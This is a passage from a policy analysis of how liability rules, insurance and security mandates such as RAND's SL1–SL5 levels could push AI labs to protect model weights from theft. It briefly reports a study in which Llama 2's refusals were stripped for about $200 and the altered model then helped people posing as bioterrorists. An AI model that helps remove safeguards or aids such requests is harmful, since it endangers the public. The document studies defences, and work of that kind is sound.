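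This advantage depends on courts knowing how much a lab should spend on security, and real courts don't know this. It also disappears when harm is hard to trace to a lab. If victims win one case in four, ignoring the standard costs a lab $356 million a year, less than the $379 million it would cost to meet it, so the lab spends the same $256 million on security under either rule.

Shavell's ranking also depends on treating care as effort instead of money. Where care costs money, as security does, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds instead that strict liability produces more care than negligence. In this example, if every dollar spent on security also reduced what victims could collect, the lab's best spending under strict liability would change by only about $2 million, and negligence would still lead the lab to spend more.

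### Could today's labs pay?

The largest labs could probably pay for any harm short of a catastrophe. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is about seven times the $18 billion in the example. *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the same filing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. thezvi attributes the loss to a rising share price, which forced the company to revalue notes that investors could convert into shares, so the loss looks worse than it was.

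Victims could collect less than Anthropic's cash on hand, however. It has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by thezvi's count, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for the same assets. The company's expected value of more than $1 trillion would not help much either, because it would fall sharply after a disaster involving a stolen Anthropic model, just when victims would sue. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the filing lists theft by foreign states and by insiders, including people who take jobs under false identities, as a risk.

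Smaller labs can pay less in damages, and any company could put a dangerous model in a subsidiary with few assets. The Future of Life Institute's model bill partly prevents this by extending liability to whoever has day-to-day managerial authority over developing the models, but it exempts passive investors and lenders. Shavell's reasoning supports the distinction, since making someone else liable reduces risk only if they can control what the injurer does. However, the exemption also prevents victims from collecting damages from the investors.

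### Punitive damages

Courts could make up for harm that victims can't trace by awarding larger damages in the cases victims win. If the lab pays for one theft in four, each award would have to be four times the harm, or $72 billion, to bring its security spending back to $369 million. That works only if the lab has $72 billion. The lab with $8 billion can pay no more than that, so multiplying damages wouldn't increase its security spending. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* observes that lawyers and economists long used the same terms for injurers who are never found and injurers who can't pay, and proposes distinguishing the two. The distinction is useful here because larger awards can correct for the first problem but not the second.

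Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a different use for punitive damages. Weil argues that ordinary damages are inadequate because most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He would therefore make labs pay earlier, in smaller cases that could easily have gone much worse. If a criminal used a stolen model for a modest fraud when the same model could have helped him shut down a power grid, the court would add to the victims' compensation a sum for the disaster that the lab had risked.

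Suppose that the $18 billion external loss in the example is an average, so that nine thefts in ten do $1 billion of harm and the tenth does $171 billion. A lab that can pay at most $8 billion expects to pay ordinary damages of $1.7 billion per theft, and spends $200 million on security. If courts raise awards in the small cases to $8 billion, the lab expects to pay $8 billion per theft and spends $300 million. To get it to spend $369 million, courts would have to collect about $19 billion in each small case, which is more than the lab has.

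Weil acknowledges this limit. He calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only ten near misses they probably could not make developers guard against the most extreme risks. He also concedes that labs might work to prevent the small, embarrassing cases without doing much about the large ones. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm also reduce the large risk. Theft partly meets that condition, since a well-guarded model is safe from anyone trying to steal it. But small harms would mostly come from criminals, and large ones from states or groups that a lab could hardly stop with defenses built against criminals.

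The proposal also loses part of strict liability's appeal, because a court would have to estimate how large a disaster that didn't happen would have been and how likely it was. Weil wants technical researchers to develop ways of making these estimates. Until they do, the award would depend largely on which expert the jury believed.

### Compulsory insurance

A lab that couldn't pay damages in full could insure against them, but it has little reason to. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of liability cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. The state can require him to buy insurance, but whether that makes him more careful depends on how well the insurer can observe his precautions.

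Suppose the law requires the imaginary lab to carry $18 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the chance of theft multiplied by $18 billion. If the insurer can see how good the lab's security is, each improvement lowers the premium, so the lab spends $369 million on security and pays a premium of $90 million a year. If the insurer can't tell, it charges the same whatever the lab does. The lab then considers only its own $2 billion loss and spends $139 million, as it would with no liability, and the insurer has to charge $900 million. Victims would collect in full either way, but in the second case the requirement would reduce security spending by the lab with only $8 billion, which would have spent $300 million without it.

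Governments have banned liability insurance for fear that insured people would take less care, as the Soviet Union apparently did. Another remedy is to admit only companies with enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause, which Shavell considers too blunt. It would bar a lab worth $10 billion from an activity that, with good security, is expected to cause others $90 million in losses a year. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance can also wrongly keep out parties with few assets.

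Insurers can ask a lab for security audits, set conditions, refuse cover and investigate claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs these tools against moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, though it did not fund the research. He concludes that insurance most reliably reduces harm from catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers do little to discipline a company over those. Theft of a lab's model fits this description well, since a patient in a hospital hacked with the stolen model is not the lab's customer.

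Trout doesn't expect a suitable insurance market to appear by itself. He recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks at a few major developers, through a single specialized insurer that the developers ideally own together. The mandate would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. He notes evidence against relying on insurers, including cases where they underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged clients to hide information or tick boxes. Insurers would find a lab's security hard to price in any case, because they have almost no known thefts of frontier weights to learn from, compared with millions of car crashes.

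### Proposals that cover stolen weights

Most liability proposals for AI deal with models that a lab released, but two from 2023 cover stolen weights explicitly.

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 17 people posed openly as bioterrorists and asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 for advice on a historical virus. One was the version Meta trained, and the other had been altered by other developers to remove its refusals. Meta's version almost always refused the malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody obtained everything they needed in the one to three hours they had, though one person came very close. Altering the model cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train it. The experiment had no comparison group using only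 web searches, so it is better evidence of how easily refusals can be removed than of how much the model helped.

They propose making developers liable for damage above a set number of deaths or amount of money, whoever causes it, if the developers released the weights or failed to protect them from outside attackers or insiders. Developers would have to insure against this liability or face severe criminal penalties. Premiums would rise with the model's biological capabilities. The authors expect developers to hire good outside evaluators to lower their premiums, which would answer the complaint that liability discourages labs from studying the dangers of their own models. But the proposal would also require evidence that the risk was known, which gives a lab a reason not to look for it.

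Gopal and colleagues would allow a cap on liability like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate people. In the example, an $8 billion cap affects a rich lab the way a lack of money affects a poor one, and the rich lab stops spending on security at $300 million.

Accounts of the nuclear precedent differ. Gopal and colleagues write that the owner of a nuclear plant is liable for any damage it causes, regardless of fault. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write in *Catastrophic Liability* that operators are liable for harm by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security, which is closer to negligence. They want AI companies, like nuclear operators, to stay responsible for misuse by others.

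Mackenzie Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, presented the other proposal to the US Senate for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group on law and AI. He asked Congress to consider two options. One was strict liability for malicious use of stolen models ("exfiltrated systems") and of openly published weights. The other was a duty to keep weights secure, which an agency could update. He argued that liability won't deter thieves and terrorists because they already know they are breaking the law, while a court may not hold the developer liable because the criminal acted last.

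Some critics think strict liability is unfair to a company that did everything it could. They would keep negligence but reverse the burden of proof, so that a lab would have to show it had been careful. For theft, this would improve on present law because the lab holds nearly all the evidence about its own defenses, but the court would still have to decide how much security is enough.

Scholars also disagree about how much to rely on liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues treat tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, while Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would make it the main tool of AI governance. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), by February 2026 his framework consisted of strict liability, punitive damages, and compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous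 capabilities.

### Harm that no court can price

In the previous section, $12 billion of the external loss was injury and property damage. Suppose the other $6 billion is a military advantage that a rival state gains from the model. Citizens can't sue for that loss, and a jury couldn't put a figure on it. Even if victims always win and collect, the lab then faces a loss of $14 billion instead of $20 billion. It spends $333 million on security, which closes about 85 percent of the gap.

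That benefit depends on who steals the weights. An intelligence service that uses them only to design weapons injures nobody who could sue. If the lab expected only thieves of that kind, strict liability would leave its spending at $139 million. Weil accepts that liability handles long chains of causation badly, and gives election interference as a case where nobody would be entitled to sue. He adds that liability does little to deter governments, which are generally immune from lawsuits and whose officials respond more to political pressure than to money.

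A state could impose a penalty for harm that nobody can sue over. The Future of Life Institute's template lets a state attorney general seek civil penalties, but it caps them at $5 million for most violations and lifts the cap only for disruption of critical infrastructure. A $5 million penalty for each theft would raise the imaginary lab's yearly spending by about $250,000.

### How labs might respond

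The worst side effect would come from a law that covered theft but not publication. Arnold warned the senators that a lab could then escape liability by publishing its weights.

Suppose the imaginary lab has an older model whose secrecy is worth only $300 million to it, while a theft would still cost others $18 billion. Under strict liability for theft, keeping the model secret costs the lab about $460 million a year in security and expected payments, while publishing it costs $300 million once. Deleting the weights would also end the annual expense, but a lab that publishes can keep using the model and earns some goodwill. So the lab publishes, and a loss to others that had about a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year becomes nearly certain. The incentive to publish is weaker for a new model, whose secrecy is worth billions.

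Treating publication and theft alike would remove this incentive. Gopal and colleagues would do that, and the Future of Life Institute's template makes a lab that publishes weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. Such rules might also lead labs to stop publishing models that are useful and mostly harmless, and Arnold calls open release a major source of innovation. To limit this effect, he suggested that Congress could apply strict liability only to the largest developers or let labs apply for a safe harbor, which protects those that meet a stated standard from liability. But a safe harbor requires someone to know what the standard should be, which is the problem strict liability was supposed to avoid.

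Labs might also stop looking for thefts. If a lab's records would let every victim trace the harm, strict liability costs the lab $469 million a year. If it keeps poor records and victims win one time in four, the cost is $356 million. Poor records therefore save the lab about $112 million a year, which it can weigh against the value of catching intruders early. A law could reward labs that report a theft promptly, for example with lower damages, and Kierans and colleagues cite research on the nuclear industry in which good documentation of safety governance reduced liability. But a reward helps only if the lab expects that someone might discover the theft anyway.

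Spending on legal defense can also weaken the incentive to invest in security. Suppose victims would win half their cases, and the lab could halve their chances by spending $500 million on its defense after a theft. Doing so would reduce its expected damages by $4.5 billion, so the lab would spend the money. Anticipating this, it spends $264 million a year on security instead of $309 million, and the chance of theft rises from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Society bears both the legal expenses and the harm from additional thefts.

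Finally, a lab might move abroad. It would still be liable to people it hurt in countries with strict rules, as Weil notes, but victims might not be able to collect if it had few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Strict liability for theft alone gives labs fairly little reason to move, since its extra cost in the example is $230 million a year and moving a frontier lab would cost a great deal more.

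### Information, enforcement and distortion

Strict liability requires little information, and it tolerates mistakes in setting damages. If courts always awarded twice the true external loss, the fully liable lab would spend $433 million on security, and if they awarded half, it would spend $309 million. Either error costs society less than $25 million a year. Courts would find it harder to establish which lab the model came from, and they can't make up for failing to do so by estimating the loss accurately. Weil's punitive damages would require considerably more information.

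Enforcing strict liability needs no inspectors, because victims bring the cases, but those cases are very rare. At a 1.5 percent yearly risk, a chief executive who expects to stay five years has less than an 8 percent chance of facing such a lawsuit in that time, and may care less about it than the shareholders' interests would justify. Compulsory insurance would turn that remote risk into a yearly premium, which is a better argument for it than the fear that a company like Anthropic couldn't pay for an ordinary disaster.

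Careful drafting of a strict liability rule can deal with labs' incentive to publish, though this would hinder open release somewhat. Their incentive not to look for thefts is harder to remove, because nobody can sue until someone knows that a theft took place. To remove it, someone outside the lab would have to be able to check its records, and a liability rule gives nobody that power.

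## What should a mandated security level require?

A security mandate requires a lab to protect its models before anything goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on victims being able to trace the harm or the lab being able to pay for it. But someone has to decide in advance how much protection is enough. The most workable mandate would probably name specific controls against criminals and insiders, because security experts largely agree on what stops them. Experts disagree about what stops foreign intelligence services, so for those attackers it would do better to state the required result and leave more of the method to the labs. Most of the laws passed so far mainly require labs to write and follow a security plan, without specifying controls or results.

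### RAND's five levels

The usual reference for security levels is RAND's 2024 study of model weight theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI labs, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level for each. A lab at security level 3 (SL3) can probably stop attackers of the third class and all weaker ones.

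| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, limits on who can open sensitive files, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by several people for sensitive steps |
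| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defense |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level adds to the controls of the one below. At SL2 a lab follows good industry practice everywhere, but the level doesn't cover disloyal employees, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for such a lab. SL3 adds protection against them. At SL4 a lab builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One such protection is a cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A cap is useful because the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and copying two terabytes at one megabyte per second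 would take 23 days.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued about details of SL3, and disagreed about fundamentals at the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 controls would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab must limit access to the weights to a few tens of people, and whether caps on outgoing data work at all. RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", so a legislature that copied them into law would be using them for a purpose RAND did not intend.

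### Where labs stand, and what the top levels would cost

There are few public estimates of the labs' current security levels. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that helps labs prepare for the highest level. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. The Financial Times' sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in December 2026. These estimates suggest slow progress over a year and a half, but neither rests on a published audit.

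Labs' promises were also modest. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, writes that Google DeepMind's published plan was to reach only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He read OpenAI's plan for comparable models as committing the company to no concrete security measures.

RAND doesn't estimate what each security level would cost, but it notes that cost and effort rise significantly from one to the next. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies, would cost tens of billions of dollars. He would start with a feasibility study and small pilot sites.

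*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes how a lab could defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The lab would cut its research network off from the outside world and keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building. Only code that the lab had tested and signed could run in the enclaves. The lab would move large amounts of data on encrypted disks, and its buildings would follow the US standards for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence. The task force wants labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on measures that take years, such as construction and new security features in chips.

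Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an SL5 facility costs $20 billion and lasts ten years, or $2 billion a year. If it lowered the yearly risk of theft by 5 percentage points, it would be worth building only if a theft cost society at least $40 billion. If it lowered the risk by 0.5 points, a theft would have to cost at least $400 billion. Neither case justifies the facility for the imaginary lab's model, whose theft would cost $20 billion. A mandate should probably reserve SL5 for models whose theft would be much worse, or let several labs share a site.

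### Three ways to write the rule

A legislator can write a security mandate as a list of named controls, a required outcome, or a duty to write and follow a plan.

Named controls tell a lab what it must do and give an inspector something to check. If a rule says to keep the weights only on servers, an inspector can check during a visit whether the lab complies. But *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that specific rules can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes.

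A required outcome specifies which attacker a lab must be able to stop, such as a crime syndicate, and leaves the method open. RAND's levels, without their lists of controls, are outcomes of this kind. Labs can then use whatever works best on their own systems and change it as attackers improve. But nobody can see directly whether a lab could stop a crime syndicate, so the inspector has to infer it from tests and judgment, and the lab can't be sure it complies until the inspector agrees.

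A duty to plan requires the lab to write and publish its own security plan, then follow it. This draws on the knowledge of the people who know the systems best, and a legislature can pass it quickly because it doesn't have to settle any technical questions. But it lets the lab decide how much security to provide, and that decision creates the security gap. The hypothetical lab could publish a plan to spend $139 million, follow it perfectly, and still run a 5 percent risk of theft.

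Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from broad principles to specific rules. For most parts of frontier safety, they would begin with principles under close supervision and add rules as knowledge improves. They already put weight security in the middle of the spectrum because national security experts have long experience with such threats, some of it classified. They also argue that rules should be more specific where a company's interests diverge from the public's, as they do when a security gap exists. This argument counts against relying on plans alone.

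The level of agreement among RAND's experts suggests where each form of requirement fits. Up to SL3, a regulator could list most of the controls and let a lab substitute others that work as well. At SL4, it would do better to require the outcome. This division is awkward because the security gap is probably widest for state spies, the attackers for whom the right controls are least settled.

The rule will also need updating, and legislatures are slow, so the law would normally state the required level and leave the details to a regulator or a standards body. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary standards that build up to SL4 and SL5. A lab that profits from underspending on security has little reason to adopt a voluntary standard, but a government can give the standard legal weight. In the EU, a company that follows an officially recognized standard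 is presumed to comply with the law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first tell the government how they protect their weights, with requirements becoming stricter and more formal as models become more dangerous.

A mandate that protected only model weights would leave out the research ideas behind them. A rival state might steal those ideas and train a similar model itself, though it would have to pay for the training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* finds 44 ways to steal such ideas, some of which a spy could learn from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It proposes a separate five-level security scale for them.

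### What the regulator must know

Every mandate requires someone to decide which security level each model needs. RAND's scale describes only what each level requires. To choose a model's level sensibly, the regulator has to estimate the external loss from its theft before one has happened.

What a regulator must know depends on the type of rule. To write a rule that names specific controls, it must know which ones work against which attackers, and whether they suit systems as different as a research cluster and a public service with millions of users. A rule that sets a required outcome takes less engineering knowledge at the start, but the regulator must know what attackers can do and how to test a defense against them. A rule that requires each lab to write and follow a security plan takes almost no knowledge when the law passes, but a regulator that never acquires any can check only whether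 the lab followed its plan, not whether the plan was adequate.

A regulator with access to intelligence could set the required security level better than a lab, even if it understood the lab's computers less well. Gabriel Weil argued for liability on the grounds that labs know far more about their systems than regulators do, but regulators can know more about state attackers. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Labs have little evidence beyond public cases, so their estimates would understate the threat.

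Someone also has to decide when a model becomes dangerous enough to need a higher security level. The SL5 draft leaves this to the lab, which is reasonable for a voluntary standard. Under a mandate, that discretion would give the lab a reason to set the threshold high or test less thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

### Prices and quantities

A security mandate sets a quantity, while strict liability puts a price on theft. Economists' standard comparison of the two approaches, from Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), assumes that the regulator doesn't know exactly what compliance costs a firm. If the regulator sets a quantity, the firm supplies it whatever the cost. If the regulator sets a price, the firm supplies more when its costs are low and less when they are high.

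When the cost and the benefit of each extra unit both change at a roughly steady rate, the expected advantage of the price over the quantity is

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

where σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of an extra unit, c is how steeply that cost rises, and b is how steeply the benefit of an extra unit falls. The price is better if c is larger than b, and the quantity is better if b is larger.

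In the worked example, a unit of protection is a one-percentage-point cut in the yearly chance of theft. Every point saves society the same $200 million, so b is zero. The lab's cost per point rises steeply, from $22 million for the cut from 5 to 4 percent to $69 million for the cut from 2 to 1 percent. A price is therefore better than a mandate, as long as the lab actually pays it.

The table shows the total yearly cost to society if the regulator assumes the curve from the example but is wrong about how much security the spending buys. If spending works half as well as assumed, the lab needs $200 million to achieve what the regulator expected from $100 million.

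| How well spending works | Strict liability, with every victim paid in full | Rule: spend $369m | Rule: cut the risk to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the regulator assumed | $469m | $469m | $469m |
| Twice as well | $269m | $371m | $284m |
| Half as well | $799m | $1,001m | $838m |

Full liability does best in every row because the lab adjusts to what it knows about its own defenses. The required outcome comes close, since the lab must keep spending until the risk is low enough. The fixed budget does worst. This is a good reason to prefer outcomes to spending targets or lists of controls, but it depends on the regulator being able to measure a 0.5 percent risk, which no one can do.

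In practice, however, liability doesn't make the lab pay for all the harm it causes. If victims win one case in four and the lab can pay at most $8 billion, strict liability costs society $708 million a year. If the curve is right, any mandate that makes the lab spend between about $208 million and $704 million costs society less.

A mandate can therefore be far from the best amount and still help. The total cost to society is $1,139 million without regulation, $578 million if required spending is $250 million ($119 million too low), and $610 million if it is $600 million ($231 million too high). A regulator who is unsure of the best amount should aim high, because setting the requirement $200 million too low costs society an extra $438 million a year, while setting it $200 million too high costs an extra $114 million.

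### When a rough rule does harm

This comfort rests on three assumptions, and a mandate can be worse than nothing if one of them fails.

The benefit of a mandate depends partly on whether the required spending buys protection. Suppose the rule names controls that cost $369 million. If less than about $165 million of that spending helps against the thieves the lab faces, society pays more than it would with no rule. A list of controls that an agency wrote for ordinary office networks could easily include too many that don't help.

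The required level is also right only if the external loss is as large as the regulator thinks. If open-weight models catch up quickly and a theft costs outsiders only $3 billion, the unregulated lab still spends $139 million on security, and the total yearly cost to society is $389 million. A rule that requires $369 million, which was optimal for the larger loss, now brings that total to $394 million, and one that requires $600 million brings it to $602 million. A mandate needs a way to relax the required level as a model ages, which legislatures often forget.

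The last assumption is that each extra million lowers the risk a little. Protection against a state may instead come in steps. Suppose that spending beyond the first $139 million doesn't lower the risk further until it reaches $500 million, enough for a complete program that cuts the risk from 5 to 0.5 percent. A mandate of $450 million then costs society $1,450 million a year, which is worse than no rule, because the lab pays for most of the program without reducing the risk any further. At $500 million the cost falls to $600 million. Setting the mandate 10 percent too low therefore more than doubles the cost to society, which is the case where Weitzman's argument favors quantities over prices.

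Weak liability also fails here, because a lab that expects to pay for one theft in four would still stop spending at $139 million. The full program would cost the lab more than it saved. If the steps are real, a minimum level set comfortably above the step works better, and the regulator must find out where it is.

### What present laws require

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine American, European and voluntary frameworks as they stood in June 2026 and finds that nearly all require security measures such as protecting model weights. None of the laws in the table below sets a security level in RAND's sense.

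| Rule | Dates | Who must comply | Duty on model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Providers of models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and of others the EU designates | Adequate protection; signatories of the Code must name the attackers they intend to stop |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Developers with a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a plan that covers unreleased weights |
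| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Publish and follow a plan, much as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed July 2026, in force from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access |
| Australia's proposal | Announced November 10, 2026 | Frontier AI companies that operate in Australia | Maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment |

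The EU comes closest to setting a level. Its Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is a way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that covers non-state outside attackers, disloyal insiders, and any other attackers they expect given the model's capabilities. This minimum covers roughly the same attackers as SL3. The Code lists measures for meeting it but allows alternatives. Each signatory still decides whether its model needs protection against states.

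California chose to require a plan in SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. They defend this as a way to gather evidence while the risks are still uncertain, and note that New York and Illinois followed the same model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required protections appropriate to the model's risks, which is closer to requiring an outcome. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to CSIS, state proposals that resemble existing industry practice have become law, while heavier ones have generally failed.

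The Illinois law sounds more demanding, as Nee describes it in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. It requires developers to adopt safeguards as well as write about them, but it does not specify which attackers the safeguards must stop. Illinois also requires outside evaluators, whose work the next section covers.

Australia's proposal is the least settled. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", but that the government has not yet published draft legislation, the size of the penalties, a starting date or a definition of the companies covered. The proposal could still become any of the three types of rule.

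The penalties in these laws differ more than the duties do. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation, and New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a law ordered the imaginary lab to spend $369 million, the lab would save about $140 million a year by ignoring it. A $1 million fine wouldn't be enough to make the lab comply, though the damage to its reputation might be. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be enough if the lab expected to be caught every year and had a turnover above about $4.7 billion.

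### Side effects

Mandating specific controls often leads to box-ticking, and RAND warns that a prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's own weaknesses. The danger is large for model weights because strong protection in one place doesn't make up for a gap in another. A lab could pass every item on a list and still lose its model through a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server. Requiring the lab to hire skilled attackers to test its defenses, which RAND includes from SL3 upward, is a partial remedy because the attackers don't follow the list.

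High security also slows research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it. The SL5 draft would let so little data pass between enclaves that training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible. Thiergart said in her talk that dividing information as strictly as secret government programs do would reduce labs' productivity prohibitively. She also said that American security clearances are too slow for the industry and that frontier engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. Building to a higher standard can also take longer. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay from any cause would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life.

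Part of this loss goes away when every lab is under the same rule, because a careless rival no longer gains an advantage. Society still loses the research that nobody does, and labs in countries without the rule still gain an advantage. If each dollar spent on security also cost society a dollar in slower research, the best spending in the example would fall from $369 million to $300 million. That is a reason to lower the requirement somewhat, but not to leave the lab at $139 million.

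A fixed requirement burdens new companies more than established ones. A lab just above California's $500 million revenue threshold would have to spend 74 percent of its revenue to reach $369 million. Exempting small companies solves this but creates a gap, since the harm from a stolen model depends on what the model can do, not on who sells it. The EU addresses this gap by keeping the power to designate smaller models individually.

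A lab could not avoid most of these rules by moving its head office, because the European and Australian ones apply to companies that do business there. It could avoid them by leaving the market. Suppose a small country brings the imaginary lab $50 million of profit a year and is the only one to require $369 million of security. The lab would leave, its weights would be no safer, and people in that country could still be harmed if the weights were stolen. If several large markets required the same level, the lab could satisfy all of them with one program, and leaving would cost far more than complying. This is a practical reason to use a shared scale such as RAND's, even if its levels are rough.

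A lab can escape a duty to guard weights by publishing them, just as it can escape strict liability for theft. The plan that SB 53 requires covers only unreleased weights. Relaxing the duty as a model ages, or putting conditions on publication, would weaken the incentive to publish weights to avoid the duty.

### If no lab can stop a determined state

Critics of high mandated levels can argue that money spent on security may be wasted if a foreign state will get the weights anyway. They can cite RAND, which judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5. RAND also lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organizations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

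In the worked example, suppose a state has a 2 percent chance each year of stealing the model, and nothing the lab does can change that. This adds $400 million a year to the expected loss at every level of spending, so the best spending against everyone else stays at $369 million. Theft by criminals or competitors would still do harm after a spy agency has a copy, particularly if the agency keeps it to itself.

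State attacks aren't all equally determined either. RAND counts more than 100 operations a year by a leading state at the level SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the top-priority kind. Thiergart, who wants SL5 within a few years and thinks the effort started about three years late, still says that labs can make attacks a lot more expensive. States will attempt expensive attacks less often, or against fewer labs. But frontier labs may be among the few top-priority targets, which would weaken this argument. The SL5 draft assumes they will be once models can automate AI research.

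Nevo instead proposes building the ability to reach SL5 without requiring anyone to use it yet. He argues that developing secure chips, buildings and vetting procedures doesn't in itself slow AI progress, and saves years if the need arises. This suggests that legislators should require labs to prepare for SL5. If a law demanded SL5 today, every lab would violate it, and the regulator would have to choose whom to punish. Labs could comply with a requirement to plan their next data centers so that they can be upgraded.

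A lab cannot do everything SL5 requires on its own, though. RAND expects labs to need help from the national security community, and the SL5 draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without that help.

### Judging the mandate by the three tests

A regulator needs more information to set a mandate than to impose strict liability. It must estimate the external loss for each model in advance and know enough about attackers to choose a security level. It can tolerate large errors in the amount of spending if it errs on the high side, but not errors about which measures work. If it mandates an outcome instead of a list of controls, it needs to know less about each lab, but inspections are harder.

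The main advantage of a mandate is that regulators can enforce it before a theft occurs. An inspector can find that a lab keeps its weights on a laptop even if nobody has stolen them. A mandate also covers harm that courts can't value in money, such as a military advantage, and it binds labs that could never pay damages. Its weakness is that it gives a lab no reason to do more than the rule requires or, if the rule dictates the method, to look for a cheaper way of stopping thieves.

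At SL4 and SL5, a mandate causes larger distortions than liability does, because the controls at those levels change how a lab does its research. Up to SL3 the distortions are probably small, since the controls are mostly good practice that leading labs already follow or say they are adopting. A mandate for SL3 with named controls would therefore be fairly safe to pass now, but if the leading labs are as close to SL3 as the estimates suggest, it would mainly affect the labs behind them.

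## How can an outsider check a lab's security and penalize failures?

A security mandate works only if someone outside the lab can tell whether the lab complies and can penalize it if it doesn't. Every method of checking misses some failures, so a regulator needs several methods with different weaknesses. Penalties must be large enough that the lab would rather pay for good security than risk getting caught. The FRONTIER Act, a detailed federal bill from 2026, would allow fines of that size, but it would let each lab write most of the plan that auditors check it against.

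### Why a clean record proves little

Inspectors learn little about a lab's security by waiting for thefts, even over many years. Suppose an inspector thinks the imaginary lab is equally likely to spend $139 million a year on security (a 5 percent annual risk of theft) or $369 million (0.5 percent). After one year without a theft, she should be 51 percent confident that the lab spends the larger sum, and after ten such years, 61 percent. If half of all thefts go unnoticed, ten years without a detected theft should raise her confidence only to 56 percent.

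An outside inspector learns more by examining the defenses themselves, but her complete report would help a thief, because it would describe the lab's network, name the employees who can reach the weights, and list the weaknesses the lab hasn't fixed. The lab therefore has a good reason to publish little of it. A lab with bad security can give the same reason, so the public can't tell which labs are hiding bad security.

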